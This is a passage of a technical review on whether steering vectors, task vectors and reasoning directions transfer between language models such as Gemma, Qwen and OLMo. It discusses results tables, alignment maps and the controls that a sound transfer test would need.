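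Chen and colleagues moved vectors that make a model answer in another language between models. For each of 20 European languages, they took the average difference between hidden states on translated and English text. They then steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 163 prompts that did not mention a language. Without a vector, the models almost always answered in English. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language for seven of the 20 languages.

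| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues divide each transferred vector's score by the score of the target's own vector and clip the ratio to between 0 and 1. They find that this ratio is close to 0 or 1 for most languages, meaning that the vector transfers either hardly at all or almost completely.

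That split partly results from how transfer is calculated. French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese count as complete transfers into the larger model mainly because that model's own vectors for them barely worked. Romanian also counts as complete, though the transferred vector scored only 1% and the model's own scored 0%. Lithuanian and Latvian count as failures because the transferred vector and the model's own both scored zero. In the other direction, the smaller model's own vector had some effect for every language. The transferred vector kept at least 80% of that effect for six languages, 15% or less for nine, and an amount in between for five.

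The differences between languages are still large, and the text used to fit the map may explain many of them. Languages more common in that web text transferred better. A map fitted almost entirely on English and a few other large languages captures little about how the two models represent Czech, so transfer could fail for Czech even if both models represent it in the same way.

Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues took them from the last token of a chat prompt, after special markers that do not occur in ordinary web text. Task vectors could also transfer less well, because they usually come from an arrow or a colon at the end of a list of examples, and a map fitted on running prose may be inaccurate at that position.

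### Moving a task stored in the weights

Weight-space task vectors can carry a whole task between models, but they need a different procedure. A weight matrix converts the inputs of a layer into its outputs, so the change $\tau_A$ that fine-tuning makes to it has two sides to translate. Rinaldi and colleagues fit a rotation for each side of every layer and compute

$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}\, \tau_A\, T_{\text{in}}^\top$$

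Transferring fine-tuning changes from one vision model to a wider one raised the wider model's average accuracy on eight image-classification datasets from 58.8% to 66.6%. Fine-tuning the wider model directly raised it to 90.4%, so the transfer supplied about a quarter of that gain. With the same data, a version that used plain least squares instead of rotations lowered accuracy to 52.3%, an instability that the rotations avoid.

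Son and colleagues improve on this by aligning gradients on the output side. In a linear layer, each training step changes the weights by a product of an input and a gradient, so the total change depends on both. Computing the gradients requires the task's training objective, so the alignment already uses information about the task.

These methods transfer what a model learned through fine-tuning. Vectors from in-context learning depend on components that the model already has, so the success of these methods does not show whether those vectors can also be moved between models.

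### Why a tone is easier to move than a task

A vector for happiness or French is weaker evidence of a general task representation than a vector for a task learned from examples, because it has much the same effect whatever the prompt is about. A French vector may only need to make French words more likely. A vector for antonyms has to produce "small" after "big" and "cold" after "hot", so it depends on later layers that combine it with the query. Some steering vectors, such as Liu and colleagues' detoxification vectors, seem able to act on the output almost directly, so they should be easier to transfer.

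The scoring also allows partial success. A transferred vector that points only roughly in the right direction can still make a text somewhat happier, which raises the average rating, whereas an antonym is scored as either right or wrong.

Both models also learned about happiness and French from similar text during training. The vectors come from contrasting passages rather than demonstrations of a new task, so these experiments cannot show whether the mapping transfers what one model inferred from its prompt to the other. A language vector might carry at most one part of a translation task. Lasnier and colleagues found that translation also needs a separate signal to preserve meaning, which none of the language transfer experiments test. Experiments with reasoning directions and Linear Task Vectors come closer to transferring a task, but their gains are even more likely to come from the fitted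 map.

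## Judging whether task information has moved between models

A transfer can look successful because of the fitted map, or because the target model already had the ability. The experiments that come closest to moving a whole task also differ in what passes between the models, and in some it is only the source model's answers.

### A Linear Task Vector from a larger model

Kwon and colleagues tested transfer from Qwen-2.5-72B to Qwen-2.5-7B on ordinary classification tasks. They wanted to help models that learn poorly from demonstrations or whose context windows are too short to fit them. In the transfer setup, the larger model saw ten demonstrations per task (14 for DBPedia, which has 14 classes), while the smaller model saw one query at a time and no demonstrations.

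Averaged over eight datasets, the smaller model scored 58.78% zero-shot, 73.57% with its own Linear Task Vector, 80.00% with the transferred one and 80.61% with demonstrations. Its own vector recovered 68% of the gain that demonstrations gave over zero-shot, and the transferred vector recovered 97%.

| Dataset | 7B, own vector | 7B, transferred vector | 7B, demonstrations | 72B, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
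| AGNews (news topics) | 78.48 | 83.24 | 83.24 | 88.08 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 77.24 | 92.68 | 83.48 | 95.64 |
| HateSpeech18 (hate speech) | 72.28 | 76.48 | 80.60 | 82.80 |
| MR (film reviews) | 87.56 | 91.36 | 92.88 | 93.88 |
| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 89.00 | 92.36 | 95.00 | 96.44 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five labels) | 33.16 | 42.48 | 46.60 | 46.12 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 66.52 | 90.24 | 76.00 | 95.80 |
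| TREC (question types) | 84.32 | 71.16 | 87.04 | 75.44 |

The transferred vector nearly tied with demonstrations on average because its gains and losses on different datasets offset each other. It beat demonstrations by 9 points on DBPedia and 14 on Subj, but did worse on five of the other datasets, including TREC, where it trailed by 16 points.

Accuracy after transfer closely follows the larger model's accuracy. Kwon and colleagues point out that transfer tends to help most where the larger model does better with demonstrations than the smaller one. Across the eight datasets, the correlation between the gain from transfer and the larger model's advantage is 0.95. On TREC, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and transfer lowered accuracy from 84.32% to 71.16%. On every dataset, the transferred vector scored between 2.5 and 6.3 points below the larger model with demonstrations.

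### Moving a task or copying answers

The way Kwon and colleagues fitted the transfer explains this pattern. Within one model, the Linear Task Vector predicts how demonstrations change the final hidden state. The two Qwen models have hidden states of different sizes, so for the transfer Kwon and colleagues predicted next-token scores (logits) instead. This requires both models to share a tokenizer, so that each position in the list of scores stands for the same token.

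Let $s_c(x)$ be the larger model's score for label $c$ when it has demonstrations. Let $h(x)$ be the smaller model's zero-shot hidden state and $u_c$ its output weights for that label. Using 256 unlabelled queries from the same task, the method finds the correction $w_c$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{256} \big(s_c(x_j) - u_c \cdot h(x_j) - w_c \cdot h(x_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w_c \rVert^2$$

Writing $\theta_c = u_c + w_c$ turns this into

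$$\sum_{j=1}^{256} \big(s_c(x_j) - \theta_c \cdot h(x_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta_c - u_c \rVert^2$$

As within one model, the result is a linear classifier on the smaller model's zero-shot state. Here the classifier is trained to reproduce the larger model's scores, with a penalty for moving far from the smaller model's own output weights. No hidden state from the larger model enters the smaller one. This is a simple case of knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

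The procedure would work just as well if the label scores came from any other system, or from a person, so its success does not show that the larger model's representation of the task is now inside Qwen. There is still some reason to call it a transfer of task information, because the larger model had to infer the task from its demonstrations before it could score the queries, and the correction works on queries that were not used for fitting.

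Subj illustrates what the fit contributes. The transferred vector scored 90.24% on this task, well above the smaller model's 76.00% with its own demonstrations. The smaller model's zero-shot state must already have separated the two classes quite well, and fitting the classifier to the larger model's scores set the boundary between them. Fitting the same kind of classifier to 256 correct labels would show whether the larger model's scores add anything beyond good labels.

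A single task vector is also unlikely to transfer between models in this way. In a test within Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon and colleagues replaced the matrix with one fixed vector at the final layer. Accuracy was 55.72%, compared with 63.48% for zero-shot prompting and 75.21% for the matrix. The method transfers a rule for adjusting each query's scores from one Qwen model to another.

### A shared space for comparing tasks

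Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Task Embeddings Across Multiple Models*, also worked from outputs, but for a different purpose. They wanted to compare the tasks that different models perform, including models with incompatible hidden states. Their method treats a language model together with its prompt as one unit:

1. Run each model on the same varied collection of unlabelled texts and record its outputs.
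2. Train a separate small model, T5, to give those outputs for those texts.
3. Use the result of that training as the embedding of the task. In one version, this is a short set of vectors added to T5's attention layers, the only part that changes.

The embeddings all come from the same T5 model, so they share one space. The embeddings for BERT, GPT-2 and T5 formed two main clusters, one for classification and one for question answering. A dataset of yes/no questions fell among the classification tasks, which makes sense because its answers work like labels.

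Wang and colleagues used the space to choose prompts. They embedded a dataset using its correct answers and picked the prompt with the most similar embedding. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen prompts reached 98.4% of the accuracy of the best of 13 prompts for Llama 2 70B and 75.0% for Llama 2 13B.

These embeddings can identify similar tasks in different models, but they do not make those models perform a task. Wang and colleagues compare the method to knowledge distillation. Models can therefore share a common space for tasks even if their internal representations are not similar, because only their outputs may be similar.

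### A direction for step-by-step reasoning

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did move something internal. They propose the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that a model's capabilities correspond to directions in a small subspace of its hidden states, and that a linear map can carry those directions to other models. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the source model on unlabelled questions in two versions, one that shows the capability and one that doesn't. The versions can be two prompts for one model, or a base model and its instruction-tuned descendant. At each layer, take the average difference between the last-token hidden states, or the main direction along which the differences vary.
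2. Run the source and target models on the same questions in the version without the capability. Keep the $k$ strongest directions in each model's hidden states and fit a $k \times k$ matrix $W$ between them by least squares.
3. Map the direction from step 1 into the target and add it at every layer while the model writes its answer. Rescale each hidden state to its original length.

With $V_S$ and $V_T$ for the directions kept in the source and target, the complete map is

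$$R = V_T W^\top V_S^\top$$

This map is fitted without any hidden states recorded while the target model shows the capability, so it can't simply reproduce the target's own vector, as a map fitted on the texts that define a steering vector could.

In the first experiment, the two versions were a prompt that asked only for the answer and one that ended "Let's think step by step". Balasubramanian and colleagues moved the resulting direction from Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B. With the answer-only prompt, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. The same model scored 17.9% when simply prompted to think step by step, so the gain need not reflect a new mathematical ability.

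The table compares the two ways of getting a model to reason in steps. Each figure is the gain in percentage points over the answer-only prompt, averaged over MATH and two sets of school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP.

| Target | Source | Gain from the prompt | Gain from the transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 48.3 | 44.4 |
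| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B | 25.6 | 15.2 |

In most rows, the direction has almost the same effect as a five-word instruction. How much a target model gains seems to depend mainly on how well it can reason once something triggers its reasoning.

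Balasubramanian and colleagues report that transfer usually helps more from a small model to a large one than the reverse. They suggest that larger models contain most of the mechanisms of smaller ones, while a small model may lack the mechanisms that a larger model's direction relies on. For Gemma-2, a simpler explanation is that the larger model also responds far better to the prompt. The pattern reverses in Qwen2.5, where the 7B model already reasons in steps when asked only for the answer. The two OLMo rows are better evidence of an asymmetry because they share the same target, but they provide only one comparison.

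### How little has to move

The details of the map raise a harder problem. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose $k$, the number of questions and the strength of the direction separately for each dataset, using held-out questions. The best $k$ ranged from 1 to 1,024 and was 1 in three of 24 cases. One of these was the transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on SVAMP, where they used only four questions.

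When $k = 1$, $V_T$ is a single direction in the target's own hidden states, and $W$ is a single number. Every vector $v$ from the source then becomes

$$Rv = \big(W\, V_S^\top v\big)\, V_T$$

The part in brackets is one number, and the third step discards its size, so the source model can determine only whether to add or subtract $V_T$ at each layer. In the Gemma case, even that choice may carry no information, because the direction from step 1 was a principal component, which has an arbitrary sign. Accuracy still rose from 21.0% to 74.3%.

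So a gain of more than 50 points is possible when almost nothing has come from the source model. Information may still have moved in the other 21 cases, where the map had a higher rank. Apparently there are several ways to push Gemma-2-9B into reasoning step by step, and one of its own dominant directions is enough.

### What the target learned before

The second experiment targeted an ability that a prompt can't easily bring out. The direction was the difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B, both given the step-by-step prompt. Moving it to the base version of Qwen3-14B raised accuracy on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, from 61.1% to 71.3%. The instruction-tuned 14B model scored 67.8%.

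This is stronger evidence than the first experiment in one respect. Balasubramanian and colleagues computed the direction and the map on MATH, chose the settings using two other mathematics datasets, and applied them unchanged to AGIEval and three further benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 6.4 points across the four. The comparison with the instruction-tuned model is less impressive, because that model scored below the instruction-tuned 4B model on all four benchmarks and below its own base model on one. All the models ran without their usual chat format and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered that model's scores.

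The direction mostly seems to change how the model approaches a problem. After the transfer, models started their answers in fewer ways, often with "To solve the" or "Step 1:". Their wrong answers contained less repetition, and smaller models followed the required answer format more consistently. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method draws out the target model's dormant abilities but can't add missing ones.

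The Gemma-3 results are consistent with that conclusion. Instruction tuning raised the 12B model's average on the four benchmarks from 27.4% to 59.0%. A direction from the 4B model, fitted on a few examples from each benchmark, raised it to only 29.3%, about 6% of that gain. Instruction tuning had raised the 4B model's own average from 10.8% to 45.7%, so there was a large contrast between its base and tuned versions to draw on.

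The direction helps where the target model can already do the work and only has to start, as the trigger account predicts. If it contained a procedure for solving problems, it should help most where the target lacks that procedure. Supporters of the encoding account can fairly reply that any vector needs a model able to act on it, but these results still give them no positive evidence. "Reason carefully before answering" contains nothing that the source model had to work out from demonstrations, so these experiments can't show that information learned from demonstrations moves between models.

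All the figures so far come from transfers within one family of models. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report consistent gains from preliminary transfers of step-by-step reasoning between families. These results matter because the models were trained separately. But a short phrase can also set off step-by-step reasoning, so the results are better evidence that the models share a trigger for this behaviour than that they share an encoding of tasks.

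### A success that the wrong source could produce

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026), Deng, Liu and Zhu studied facts instead of tasks and showed how easily information can seem to have moved between models. They gave one model a passage that contained the answer to a question, and a second model the same passage with the answer blanked out. They then copied internal states from the first model to the second and checked whether the second could answer.

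Copying hidden states worked well when both models were Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second model answered 20% of the questions correctly when the answer was blanked out of the passage, and 74% with the full passage. Replacing its hidden states at the blank with the first model's at layer 12 raised accuracy from 20% to 57%, without any training. But Deng and colleagues specified where the answer belonged and chose the layer by trying several, so 57% is what copying can achieve under good conditions.

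Transfer between model families failed when GPT-Neo-1.3B was used as the first model and its states were projected into Qwen's space. In tests that moved the cache (the keys and values that attention heads store for each token), the best version scored 8.0%, while a control in which neither model had been given the answer scored 8.5%. In tests that moved hidden states, no version did better than the blanked passage alone.

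Deng and colleagues blame the alignment between the models' representations. They fitted the projection for the cache on only 40 examples, so a better projection might improve the results. They also mention a more successful method, StateBridge, which uses a rotation to map last-layer hidden states from one model to another. Like most task-vector experiments, their own tests insert states into middle layers, so the rest of the receiving model has to process them.

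Caches may not transfer even between closely related models. Deng and colleagues trained a small adapter to help Qwen2.5-1.5B read caches, using only caches from that same model. The adapter worked equally well on caches from the instruction-tuned version, which had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the original model's caches. On caches from the version tuned for programming, which had a similarity of 0.9933, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. Hidden states seem to tolerate much larger changes, since accuracy held up when the researchers disturbed them to a similarity of 0.90. Task vectors might therefore still transfer between related models that cannot share caches.

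A control run by Deng and colleagues gave the most useful result for judging transfer. In one experiment, they used the same Qwen model as sender and receiver, and trained a component to decide which hidden states to pass on. This setup scored 67.7% on the questions that the receiver could answer from the full passage. When they used hidden states from a different passage, which could not contain the answer, it still scored 30.0%, well above the 19% expected without any transfer. Much of the apparent success came from the trained component, which had learned to produce likely answers regardless of which passage the hidden states came from.

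A simpler version scored only 45.4%, but it fell to 6.9% with the wrong passage. Subtracting the wrong-passage scores leaves 37.7 points for the first version and 38.5 for the simpler one, so the first version's higher score gave it no real advantage. Two other versions fell to 11.5% or less when none of the test answers had appeared in training. These drops are large enough to matter even though Deng and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, which makes small differences unreliable.

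### Controls for a real test

None of these studies extracts a vector from demonstrations in one model family, converts it with a map fitted on unrelated text, and uses it to induce the task in another family. There seems to be no published test of this kind with function vectors, though the literature is too large to be certain. In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues described the transfer of task vectors between models as "largely unexplored".

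Such a test would need four controls.

| Control | How to run it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Fit the map, and choose the layers, strength and rank, without any data from the test task | Task information that enters through the fitting |
| Wrong-task vector | Send the vector for a similar task through the same map | A general push to answer, or to give a certain kind of word |
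| Shuffled map | Refit the map after pairing each source state with the target's state for a different text | Effects that come from the target's own dominant directions |
| Target's own vector | Extract a vector for the same task in the target and inject it in the same way | Whether any extracted vector can induce the task there |

The wrong-task vector plays the same role as the wrong passage used by Deng and colleagues. As in tests within one model, the vector should come from a similar task, such as naming a country's largest city when the tested task is naming its capital.

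Testing the shuffled map would have revealed the problem with $k = 1$. Shuffling changes which states are paired to fit the map, but not the dominant directions of either model, so the transferred vector would be the same except perhaps for its sign. Experimenters should also rescale the vector after shuffling, because a map fitted on random pairs tends to produce short vectors, which could fail because of their length alone.

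The target model's own vector is needed for comparison because a failed transfer is uninformative if that vector would have failed too. Li and colleagues, for example, could not get function vectors to induce tasks in zero-shot prompts on Gemma 3 models. If a function vector from Llama also failed in Gemma 3, the transfer might not be the cause. A transferred vector can also do better than the target's own. The transferred Linear Task Vector beat the smaller Qwen model's own by more than six points because the larger model had supplied better answers. Such a result is therefore a reason to look for another source of information.

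One can combine the controls into a single score. Let $a_{\text{transferred}}$ and $a_{\text{own}}$ be the target's accuracy with the transferred vector and with its own, and let $a_{\text{control}}$ be the higher of its accuracies with the wrong-task vector and the shuffled map:

$$\text{transfer fraction} = \frac{a_{\text{transferred}} - a_{\text{control}}}{a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{control}}}$$

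Suppose a model scores 4% zero-shot, 40% with the transferred vector and 60% with its own. Measured from the zero-shot score, the transfer looks 64% complete. If a wrong-task vector scores 35%, the transfer measured from that score is only (40 − 35) / (60 − 35), or 20%, complete.

Passing all four controls would show that information about which task to do had moved, but a vector that only triggers a task the target already knows could also pass them. To test whether the vector encodes the task, we need source demonstrations that contain something the target can't already know. One option is to use Gao and Gao's arbitrary labels, "foo" and "bar", and swap them between two sets of prompts. If the vector carries the label mapping, switching sets should reverse the target's answers, and neither the map between the models nor the target's general knowledge could cause that reversal. Models can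 leave such a label mapping at the label tokens, so the first step would be to check that a single vector can carry it within one model.
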